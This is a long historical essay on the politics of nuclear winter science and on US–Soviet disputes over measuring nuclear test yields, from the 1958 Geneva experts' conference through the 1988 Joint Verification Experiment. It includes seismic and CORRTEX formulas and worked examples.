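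### What Washington knew about Soviet beliefs

The CIA drew up its assessment with the Defense Intelligence Agency and intelligence staff from the Department of Energy. The agencies wanted to know what Soviet leaders believed about nuclear winter and how they were using the idea, and took no position on whether it was real. They admitted that the leaders' private views "are not known".

The CIA's analysts had one good piece of evidence about what Soviet leaders knew of nuclear winter. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the main force behind the Soviet research, said he had personally briefed Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov and Nikolai Ogarkov, a former chief of the general staff. The analysts inferred that Soviet leaders had roughly the same information as American ones, and probably expected cold and darkness in some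 regions but not the end of life on Earth.

They had much more evidence on propaganda. Between August and October 1984, Soviet broadcasts and press releases for foreign audiences discussed nuclear winter about once a week. Foreign scientists sometimes arrived at a conference to find that their Soviet hosts had already drafted its final report. Soviet scientists admitted only in private that large uncertainties remained. At home, Soviet media avoided the awkward question of how Moscow's alarm about nuclear winter fitted with its opposition to deep cuts in nuclear arsenals.

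None of this shows that Soviet leaders disbelieved the finding, since governments also publicise things they think are true. The CIA's analysts expected no change in Soviet weapons policy because the science was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders could see no sign that the United States was changing its own programmes. Three months later, Weinberger also cited the other side's position as a reason not to change policy, writing that Washington could not relax its deterrent because it had no assurance that Moscow expected severe climate effects from every attack the United States might need to deter.

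This also undermined the second step of Sagan's argument. He had compared nuclear winter to a doomsday machine, which is useless if the enemy does not know it exists. To be reassured, a government had to accept the science and believe that its rival accepted it too, and neither government had good evidence that the other did.

Nuclear winter may also have threatened the Soviet Union more than the United States. Prevailing winds would carry smoke from America and Europe to the Soviet Union sooner than Soviet smoke reached America, and the analysts thought that Soviet farming might be more vulnerable. That gave Moscow more reason to fear nuclear winter, but also more reason to deny it in private planning, because Soviet strategy relied on massive early strikes that nuclear winter would make suicidal. The analysts therefore predicted that Soviet officials would demand a standard of proof that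 the science probably could not meet. They suggested watching civil defence for signs of real concern, such as storing enough food for a year when planning for fallout required only about 30 days' worth.

### The joint study that neither side wanted

At a congressional hearing in March 1985, Sagan proposed that American and Soviet scientists study nuclear winter as one team. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, rejected the idea, saying that Soviet scientists tainted their findings with politics (Los Angeles Times, *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*).

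The Soviet government was no keener on joint studies, if the CIA's analysts were right. They reported that senior Soviet officials had apparently vetoed joint experiments that their own scientists wanted, and that the Soviet side had not welcomed proposals to run both countries' climate models on the same inputs. The official Soviet position was that nuclear winter was already proven, and a joint study might have forced Soviet scientists to agree to a milder conclusion.

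In his report to Congress earlier that month, Weinberger had written that all the nuclear powers should have a common understanding of the climate effects. Perle, an official in his own department, then rejected the most direct way to reach that understanding. Perle's complaint had some basis, because Soviet scientists talked so differently in public and in private, but comparing models on identical inputs would have been a good way to expose exaggeration.

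### Gorbachev's recollection

Gorbachev told Salon (2000) that American and Russian models had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be, and that knowing this was "a great stimulus to us". The physicist Frank von Hippel, a former chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, said in the Retro Report film that Gorbachev had described the finding's effect on him. Von Hippel was relaying Gorbachev's own account, so his statement is not independent evidence.

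The timing is consistent with nuclear winter having influenced Soviet policy. The findings had been public for more than a year when Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and Velikhov was well placed to bring them to the leadership, although the three men he said he had briefed had all left their posts by that summer. Soviet positions also changed. In December 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, after Moscow had rejected a similar American proposal in 1981. Because that proposal predated the nuclear winter findings, the change that needs explaining is the Soviet one.

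There are several other explanations for it, and Gorbachev gave some of them himself. Salon's question had linked nuclear weapons with the environment, which invited an answer about nuclear winter. When the interviewer for PBS's *Mikhail Gorbachev* asked him in 2001 what had been wrong with the Soviet economy, he said that perestroika, his restructuring of the Soviet system, had grown out of the condition of the country and its well-educated society. A leader who wanted to repair the economy had good reason to spend less on missiles, regardless of nuclear winter. At an American college soon after he turned 80, he recalled that failures in weapons control systems could have started a nuclear war without any political decision, according to Lafayette College's *Mikhail Gorbachev*. He could have had all these motives at once, but the one he mentioned seems to have depended on the topic.

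The Chernobyl accident is a weaker alternative explanation for the early period because it happened in April 1986, three months after Gorbachev had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. It could still have influenced the 1987 treaty. Gorbachev described the accident to the Financial Times as a "real tragedy" with lessons for the future, but that remark does not connect it to a decision about missiles.

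Fear of nuclear war predated the nuclear winter research. CIA analysts noted that Soviet leaders had been saying publicly for more than 20 years that such a war would be an unprecedented disaster. Nuclear winter probably reinforced a fear that Gorbachev already had. It may have done more, but an interview given in 2000 is weak evidence of that. Minutes or private notes from 1985 to 1987 that gave nuclear winter as a reason for a particular concession would be much stronger evidence.

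### One finding, opposite policies

Soviet spokesmen used nuclear winter to argue that no defence against nuclear attack could work and that America needed no new weapons. Weinberger cited it in support of missile defence and said it made new weapons more urgent. Both sides could use the finding because it was about the damage a war would cause, and they disagreed largely about how to prevent one.

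Suppose that a war fought with full arsenals would do 100 units of damage if the climate were unaffected, and that the chance of war is 1 percent a year. Deep cuts to 1,000 warheads would lower the damage only to 80, because that many can still destroy two countries. If nuclear winter is real, war with full arsenals would do 300 units of damage, while war after the cuts would still do 80. The expected annual loss is the damage multiplied by the chance of war, so the cuts are worthwhile as long as they do not raise that chance too far.

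| | Damage with full arsenals | Damage after deep cuts | Cuts are worthwhile if the yearly chance of war stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 100 | 80 | 1.25% |
| After the finding | 300 | 80 | 3.75% |

The finding ought to persuade someone to support cuts in nuclear weapons if they think cuts would raise the chance of war from 1 percent to 2, but someone who thinks cuts would raise it to 5 percent can accept all the science and still oppose them. Weinberger warned that dramatic cuts by the United States alone would increase the risk of nuclear attack. Sagan thought that weapons beyond the threshold for nuclear winter made everyone less secure.

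The finding could also lower the chance of war by frightening leaders, which complicates the argument for cuts. If full arsenals frighten both sides into caution, going below the threshold would remove some of that caution along with the danger to the climate. Sagan's joint team could have produced a better estimate than 300, but neither government could have used a smoke model to predict how its rival would behave with fewer missiles.

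## The dispute over measuring nuclear tests, 1958 to 1987

American and Soviet scientists first tried to agree on how to detect each other's nuclear tests in 1958. Nearly 30 years later, the two governments were still arguing about how to measure a test's yield in kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT), and the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding a limit on the size of tests. The dispute was partly about geology and partly about whether to stop testing altogether.

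### Agreement in Geneva

In the 1950s the United States would not accept a test ban without a monitoring system, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out how to monitor a ban before politicians negotiated one. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reports that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that technical experts could not solve a political problem. He gave way in May 1958.

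Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 for what became known as the Conference of Experts. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* described it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts had the most trouble with underground tests. An explosion in the air produces sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris as well as seismic waves, but a deep underground one may produce only seismic waves, as an earthquake does. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, the 1.7-kiloton American Rainier explosion of 1957.

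*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the experts settled on a network for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as explosions of 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which Soviet scientists estimated at 20 a year and American scientists at 100.

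Both sides accepted a plan based on Penney's and agreed that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. They did not agree on whether every suspicious event should lead to an inspection, or whether a government could veto one.

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban and to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. He already leaned towards a ban, but he had insisted that the scientists agree before political talks could start. Their joint finding therefore changed what the United States was prepared to offer, an effect the nuclear winter research never visibly had.

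### One set of data, two readings

Negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, the month the United States completed Hardtack II, a test series that included several underground explosions. In January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the new data made small explosions look much harder to identify. They now expected Penney's network to work reliably only above about 20 kilotons, instead of 5. The British prime minister told Parliament that the information cast doubt on the system (Hansard, 1959). James Fisk, who had chaired the American delegation in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the data from Rainier, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

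Physicists at Rand worked out how a country might hide a test. An explosion packed tightly into rock crushes and cracks it, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the explosion happens in a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over the walls, and the rock springs back instead of breaking. One of the physicists, Albert Latter, calculated that a cavity could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet officials asked why a country that was serious about an agreement would spend money on finding ways around it.

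American, Soviet and British scientists met again in November and December 1959. Using the verbatim records, Barth found that the American and Soviet scientists split along national lines over the quality of the American seismographs, the cavity theory and which stations' readings to include. They also disagreed about seismic magnitude (M), a logarithmic measure of ground motion, and its relation to yield (Y, in kilotons). The American scientists fitted the data with M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and preferred M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

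At one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. The difference mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The experts of 1958 had agreed that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans later estimated 25,000, while the Soviet estimate fell to 3,000.

The meeting ended without agreement on these points. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had orders to disagree. The physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, and Latter, who opposed one, both defended the cavity theory. Even so, the scientists split entirely along national lines in the technical disputes.

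Later evidence did not fully support either side. For one common type of Nevada rock, seismologists eventually settled on a formula that gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a one-kiloton explosion, almost exactly halfway between the rival figures. The American estimates of earthquakes were much too high. Richards and Zavales recount that the seismologist Carl Romney told Congress in 1959 to expect 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that nobody could distinguish from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, the number of such earthquakes was about zero.

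The Americans were right that cavities muffle explosions, but the effect was smaller than Latter had calculated. A test in a Mississippi salt cavity weakened the low-frequency signal by a factor of about 70, according to the American Association for the Advancement of Science's *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*. The reduction is much smaller at high frequencies.

The 1958 agreement was fragile because it rested on data from a single underground explosion. All the new nuclear data then came from American tests, so the Soviet delegation could dismiss them more easily.

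In 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted that figure, although the two governments still disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. Neither properly understood how large an explosion the limit would allow. American experts thought it corresponded to about 20 kilotons. Richards and Zavales put it at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the site in Kazakhstan that later became the main Soviet test site, so the limit would have restricted Soviet tests about four times as tightly as American ones.

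In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

### The 150-kiloton limit

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon first proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure before the Soviet side could reply, because Defense Secretary James Schlesinger would accept nothing lower than 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits, so van der Vink and Paine think the United States probably chose 150 to protect its own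 weapons programme.

Several other terms mattered later:

- The limit did not take effect until 1976, which left almost two years for testing larger warheads.
- One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.
- Each country could test only at designated sites.
- After ratification, the two countries would exchange geological data and the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area.

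Both governments said they would observe the limit, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The promised exchange would have improved those measurements, but because it depended on ratification, it did not happen until 1988. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for industrial purposes such as excavation.

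### From ground motion to kilotons

To estimate a yield from abroad, seismologists usually started with the P wave, a pressure wave that travels through the Earth's interior and reaches distant stations first. They divided the height of the wave by the duration of one cycle, took the logarithm and corrected for distance. The average over many stations gave the magnitude, M, and they then solved this equation for the yield:

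M = A + B log(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B come from explosions of known yield. The United States kept its values for them secret, but it had derived the original formula from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

The last term corrects for test-site bias, the difference in magnitude between equal explosions at two sites, caused by the rock beneath them. Under Nevada, hot and possibly partly molten rock absorbs much of the P wave. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the wave well. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to a Soviet explosion without this correction will overestimate its yield.

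The US government knew about the problem by the mid-1960s. In 1965 it exploded a device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, where the rock also transmits P waves well. It announced a yield of 80 kilotons, while the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

Two formulas quoted by Richards and Zavales show how much the correction matters. For one type of wet volcanic rock in Nevada, M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, and for the main Soviet site, M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y. The Soviet-site formula gives a 150-kiloton explosion a magnitude of about 6.08. The table shows the yield an analyst would infer from that magnitude using the Nevada formula.

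| Bias subtracted from the magnitude | Inferred yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | About 470 kilotons |
| 0.2 | About 260 kilotons |
| 0.4 | About 150 kilotons |

*Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives a bias of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units for explosions in the same kind of rock. In practice the bias was 0.4 to 0.5, because the United States mostly tested in softer rock.

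Even one test site could need more than one correction. The *Semiannual Technical Summary* (1989) from NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic observatory, compared different seismic waves from 96 Soviet explosions and found a difference of about 0.15 magnitude units between opposite ends of a single testing area.

### What a "factor of two" meant

American officials described their yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, that meant 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half between 118 and 190. The range allowed for random errors, which vary from test to test, and for uncertainty about the bias, a systematic error that affects many tests in the same way.

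In 1987 Robert Barker, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons, the treaty limit, might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300 or as low as 75. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explained why this uncertainty did not leave the Soviet Union free to test at twice the limit. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of producing an estimate of 150 or lower. The chance that every estimate would be that low was about one in 1,600 for two such tests and about one in 64,000 for three. Random error could also make a 300-kiloton test look like 600, and a government planning to cheat could not control the direction of the error.

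These odds hold only if the errors in separate tests are independent. If the United States subtracted too large a bias, it would underestimate every Soviet test, and Moscow could exploit the mistake if it knew. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted this but said that calibrating the site with explosions of known yield would remove most of the danger. Washington was in fact subtracting too small a bias, which made Soviet tests look larger than they were.

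Seismologists could reduce the random error by combining P waves with other evidence, such as waves that travel along the surface and Lg waves, which the Earth's crust traps and carries over long distances. Because magnitudes are logarithms, averaging n independent estimates divides the spread of the logarithms by √n. A factor of two then becomes 2^(1/√n):

- With two methods, 2^(1/√2) is about 1.6.
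- With three methods, 2^(1/√3) is about 1.5.

Averaging the results of several methods does not remove a bias they all share. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, most seismologists thought that newer methods could reduce the uncertainty in yield estimates at the Soviet site to close to a factor of 1.5, and that calibration could reduce it to about 1.3, as in Nevada. Officials kept quoting a factor of two, partly because the government had not formally adopted the newer methods.

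### The charge of "likely" violations

Soon after the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a bias correction. But they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

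In the worked example, halving the correction makes a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 260 kilotons. The reviewers' caution was reasonable for estimating how powerful a Soviet weapon might be, but it was a poor basis for deciding whether the Soviet Union had broken a treaty, because it made false accusations more likely.

The Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that Soviet tests constituted a "likely" violation. Hafemeister (2005), who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that the government was divided that year. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the defense secretary believed a violation was probable, but the State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie in favour of the charge. The same year, Evernden and Marsh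 (1987) argued publicly in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that the accusations came from a failure to account properly for the geology.

The Office of Technology Assessment examined yield estimates for more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974. Depending on the method, about 10 had a best estimate above the limit of 150 kilotons. The same methods gave best estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. This would be expected if both countries sometimes tested close to the limit, because about half the estimates for a test of exactly 150 kilotons should come out too high. All the estimates fell within the scatter expected from legal tests, and the office concluded that the pattern was consistent with Soviet compliance.

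Sykes later calculated that the largest underground explosion at Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the Soviet Union held its biggest tests after 1976, had a yield of 193 kilotons. That explosion took place in July 1973, before the treaty. If the estimate is right, no later test there came near 300 kilotons, although some could have slightly exceeded 150.

Many of the government's critics had worked together. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Sykes sat on its advisory panel and Evernden attended its workshops. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Livermore's view is stronger evidence. The laboratory designed American nuclear weapons, yet it was one of the first groups to conclude from the statistics that the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit. The doubts in three government agencies are also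 significant.

The charge lasted until 1990, when the Bush administration stopped calling violations likely and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. Hafemeister thinks that Washington changed its position only because of the on-site measurements of 1988, and that better scientific debate should have been enough to change it.

### American instruments near the Soviet test site

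On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site. Americans and Soviets would staff the stations jointly, and the data would be open. The council began installing equipment around the Soviet site that July. According to the paper from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, American scientists had never before been allowed to work in the Soviet Union on arms control verification.

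The Soviet side also set off chemical explosions of known size so the scientists could study how the local rock carried seismic waves. One station clearly recorded a 10-tonne explosion from 255 kilometres away.

The project could not settle the argument about Soviet yields. The Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing from August 1985 to February 1987, so at first there were no nuclear explosions to record. The 10-tonne explosion was also 15,000 times smaller than a test at the treaty limit.

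The project mainly changed what Americans expected Moscow to allow, because they had seen the Soviets cooperate rather than because of a scientific result. In the 1970s, seismologists had concentrated on P waves partly because they thought stations inside the Soviet Union were unlikely. After the agreement, a group of American universities negotiated a larger network with the Soviet Academy.

It had much less effect on the White House. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The administration rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for having "no hard data" on the yields of Soviet tests.

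### The argument for stricter measurement

The administration had serious reasons to want better measurements. Barker told Congress that most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, much smaller than those of 1974. Occasional tests at 300 to 450 kilotons could therefore be more useful to the Soviet military than when Nixon signed the treaty. The yields Moscow was due to report after ratification would also not be independently checked, and the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that many experts doubted their value for that reason. The administration wanted to use CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave close to the explosion, at every Soviet test above 50 kilotons. It said this would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

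Officials also said openly that the United States would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper from Livermore, described a verifiable ban on all tests as "a contradiction in terms", because no technology could guarantee that nobody had set off a very small explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that some tests would always be too small to monitor, but thought a country might reasonably accept that risk for the benefits of a ban.

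Critics replied that the Reagan administration had raised its standard of proof. Nixon and Ford had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty because they expected repeated cheating to show up and thought one undetected large test would bring little advantage. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan administration exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban, while turning down chances to collect the missing data. They quote Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988, soon after leaving a senior Pentagon post, that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues because time spent on a technique that could not police a complete ban would make it easier to put one off.

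The critics had the stronger argument about cheating, since Barker's 300-kiloton tests would probably have shown up, especially if the Soviet Union had repeated them. But the administration was right that the United States had no independently measured Soviet explosion to check its seismic estimates against. Measuring one or two explosions on site would have provided that check without putting American equipment at every large test. In July 1987 Soviet negotiators invited American scientists to measure Soviet yields with both CORRTEX and seismic instruments, if Soviet scientists could do the same in Nevada.

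## The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 and the treaty ratified in 1990

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions on site for the first time, at one test in Nevada and another in Kazakhstan. The two governments hoped the experiment would end the argument over how to check the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the US Senate approved in 1990.

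Full-scale talks on nuclear testing opened in Geneva in November 1987. Both governments sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The negotiators decided to keep the treaty's text and write a new verification protocol for it. At the Washington summit in December, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to hold the experiment, and in January 1988 twenty testing experts from each country toured the other's test site. The two governments signed the detailed agreement at the Moscow summit on 31 May. It ran to 105 single-spaced pages with its annex, as Lamb (1988) reports in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*. Lamb, an American physicist, had done some of the analysis for the Office of Technology Assessment's study of seismic monitoring.

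### What each side could measure

Each country exploded one of its own devices, with a planned yield of 100 to 150 kilotons. The other country's scientists could measure the shock wave in the emplacement hole, which held the device, and in a satellite hole beside it. Each side also recorded the explosions at five distant seismic stations and could use the rest of its national network. On 28 June the governments exchanged yields, seismic recordings and geological data for five earlier tests each.

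In Nevada, Soviet scientists could also use seismic stations that the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had set up near the test site. The United States chose not to collect nearby seismic data in Kazakhstan. Lamb attributes this to the strong US preference for measuring the shock wave.

As its designers knew, the experiment could show that shock-wave and seismic methods disagreed but not which method was wrong, because the two sides had agreed to treat the shock-wave estimate from the emplacement hole as the true yield. The Soviet side had suggested that each country supply the device for the explosion at the other's site, so that the visitors would know from the design roughly what yield to expect, but the final agreement did not include this.

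A Soviet An-124 cargo plane flew the Soviet equipment to the United States in June, and the American equipment reached the Semipalatinsk site in July. The American part of the experiment cost about $25 million and the Soviet part about 20 million roubles, according to Soviet press reports translated in *Arms Control* (1988), a US government collection published by JPRS.

### How CORRTEX works

CORRTEX is the US method that estimates yield from the speed at which the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the explosion. It has five steps:

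1. Engineers drill a satellite hole about 10 metres from the device and slightly deeper. They lower an electrical cable into it and survey both holes to find the distance between the cable and the device.
2. A recorder on the surface sends an electrical pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 millionths of a second. The pulse bounces back from the end of the cable, and its travel time gives the cable's length.
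3. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which tells the recorder when to start the clock. The shock wave then reaches the cable and crushes it progressively upwards, so the cable gets shorter.
4. Analysts use the shrinking length and the surveyed distance to calculate how far the shock wave has travelled at each moment.
5. They find the yield that best fits this growth.

For the last step, American analysts used an equation known as the Los Alamos formula:

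R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

R is the radius of the shock wave in metres, t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds, and W is the yield in kilotons. In a 150-kiloton explosion, the shock wave is 17 metres from the centre after about 1.28 milliseconds. The estimated yield rises with roughly the sixth power of the radius, so a small error in measuring the radius causes a large error in the yield.

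| Measured radius after 1.28 milliseconds | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| 16 metres | About 106 kilotons |
| 17 metres | 150 kilotons |
| 18 metres | About 208 kilotons |

An error of one metre therefore shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The electronics could locate the crushed end of the cable to within about 5 centimetres, an error of only 2 or 3 kilotons. Surveying two holes more than 600 metres deep was a bigger problem, and a cable that did not run straight in its hole would make the explosion look too large.

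### Where CORRTEX can go wrong

The Los Alamos formula describes how shock waves grew in past American tests, almost all of them in Nevada. Lamb notes that nobody properly understood why the waves grew at similar rates in several kinds of rock. The formula works only from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds after a 150-kiloton explosion, so analysts who chose the wrong stretch of data could badly misjudge the yield. Van der Vink and Paine report that for a 62-kiloton American test in granite, a broad stretch gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons, while a narrower one gave 60. For a small test in loose sediment, even the standard stretch gave only about 60 percent of the true yield.

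The method also assumes that the shock wave spreads evenly in all directions. The canister that holds the device and its instruments can be 15 metres long. If the device sits at one end, energy rushes towards the other. Van der Vink and Paine cite calculations in which this effect can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. The host country therefore has to accept limits on the canister's size and let foreign inspectors look at it. In granite, a weaker wave can run ahead of the main shock and crush the cable early, which makes the yield look too high.

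CORRTEX infers yield from the movement of rock, as seismology does, although American officials called it a "direct" measurement. Its errors come mostly from conditions within a few metres of the device, whereas seismic errors come mostly from the rock that the waves travel through to reach distant stations. Lamb concluded that the methods complemented each other, which was a good reason to use both at a few explosions. By 1988 the United States had used CORRTEX in about 100 of its own tests, but in only a few of them was the cable in a satellite hole, the arrangement the United States wanted for monitoring Soviet tests.

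Soviet scientists had their own version of the technique. It reportedly used a series of switches that the shock wave destroyed one after another.

### What the instruments recorded

The American explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. The Soviet one followed on 14 September, 642 metres underground at Shagan River. A *Pravda* correspondent who watched from 4 kilometres away compared the shock to a hard blow against the heels.

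| Explosion | Method | Estimated yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Kearsarge | CORRTEX, American measurements | 155 and 163 |
| Kearsarge | Distant seismic stations, Soviet measurement | 140 |
| Shagan | Shock wave, American measurement | 115 |
| Shagan | Shock wave, Soviet measurement | 122 |
| Shagan | Distant seismic stations, American academics' estimate | 113 |
| Shagan | Seismic stations within 750 kilometres | 118 |

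Most of these figures reached the public through newspapers. The CORRTEX readings for Kearsarge come from the *Washington Post*, and the Soviet seismic figure from TASS, the Soviet news agency. Data from the American seismic network reportedly agreed with the device's expected yield of about 140 kilotons.

The State Department had said CORRTEX was accurate to within 15 percent in Nevada. Lamb estimated that if this was right and the true yield was 140 kilotons, the chance of one reading above 150 and another above 160 was about one in 300. He treated the two errors as independent, but both cables were near the same device in the same rock. A shared error would make the two readings less surprising, but would also mean CORRTEX was less accurate than the State Department had claimed. The Department of Energy reportedly decided to make another estimate from the chemical traces of the nuclear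 reactions.

Another possibility is that Kearsarge was larger than planned. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007) cites a 2005 newspaper interview in which Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said that the yield was 180 kilotons and that the ground above had collapsed. Timerbaev added that the Americans had asked the Soviet side not to discuss it publicly. But he had negotiated for the Soviet Union in the 1970s, not the late 1980s, and the ground often collapsed after underground tests in Nevada. The CORRTEX readings don't settle the matter, because they fall almost exactly halfway between 140 and 180 kilotons. The seismic estimates favour 140.

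The results for Shagan were much closer together. Sykes took the two on-site figures from the *New York Times*. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the seismic figure of 113 kilotons using formulas they had worked out before the explosion, so the comparison was a real test of their method. Their 95 percent confidence range was about 70 to 183 kilotons, a factor of 1.62 in either direction, so the close match was probably partly luck. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, found 118 kilotons from recordings at four closer stations.

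The Shagan result also supported the geological explanation for the old accusations against Moscow. The midpoint of the two on-site figures was about 118 kilotons. Using the formulas that Richards and Zavales give for Nevada and the Soviet site, an explosion of that size would be estimated at about 210 kilotons, well above the treaty limit, with the half-sized correction for test-site bias that American reviewers had recommended in 1977. With the full correction, the estimate would be 120 kilotons.

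However, one explosion could not calibrate all of Shagan River because magnitudes varied from one end to the other. Sykes later divided the area into three to get more accurate estimates.

### Why nobody called Kearsarge a violation

The State Department announced that Kearsarge was "in conformity" with the 150-kiloton limit. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, said its yield was clearly below the limit and neither side had a problem with it.

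There were good technical grounds for this. When a country tests close to a limit, even accurate instruments will sometimes read above it. Both CORRTEX readings were within 30 percent of 140 kilotons, and 30 percent was the accuracy Washington expected from the method at Soviet sites. The treaty also tolerated occasional slight breaches.

An accusation would have been awkward for both governments. To make one, Moscow would have had to treat CORRTEX as more reliable than its own seismic estimate. Admitting that CORRTEX was badly wrong would have weakened Washington's case for using it. A TASS commentary in JPRS, headlined "American Corrtex Registers American 'Violation'", made fun of the result but said that the true yield was 140 kilotons.

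The United States had applied a much stricter standard to Soviet tests when their estimated yields came out above 150 kilotons. This was partly defensible, because American officials knew the design of their own device but not the designs of Soviet ones. But the Soviet government had to take the Americans' word about Kearsarge, although the United States had refused to take Moscow's word about Soviet tests.

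### The data that stayed secret

By the end of 1991, neither government had officially published the yields of the two explosions or of the ten earlier tests in the exchange. The United States seems to have been the main obstacle. According to evidence in a later court case, a Soviet deputy foreign minister said in 1989 that his side had suggested making the data public but the American delegation had refused.

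The Natural Resources Defense Council and a group of lawyers sued the Department of Energy for the figures. The former American ambassador to the talks told the court that the two sides had never agreed to release them. The judge found that if Moscow had already said it was willing to release them, the United States had nothing left to negotiate. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up.

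Keeping the yields secret reduced the experiment's value as a joint technical assessment. Officials in Washington and Moscow could use the same measurements in negotiations, but scientists outside government had to argue from figures in newspapers. The two governments had already exchanged the yields, so they had no obvious need to hide them from each other.

In 1989, three Soviet scientists published data on 96 explosions from 1961 to 1972, including the yields of many of them. Sykes derived his own formula without using these yields, then found that its results closely matched the published yields of the largest explosions. This suggested that the Soviet scientists had reported the yields honestly, and it gave outside scientists a check that the official experiment had not provided.

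### The new protocol and the Senate vote

Igor Palenykh, the chief Soviet negotiator, told *Izvestiya* at the Shagan test that he wanted a mutually acceptable combination of CORRTEX and seismology, with seismology in the leading role. The United States wanted Moscow to accept CORRTEX as a routine method.

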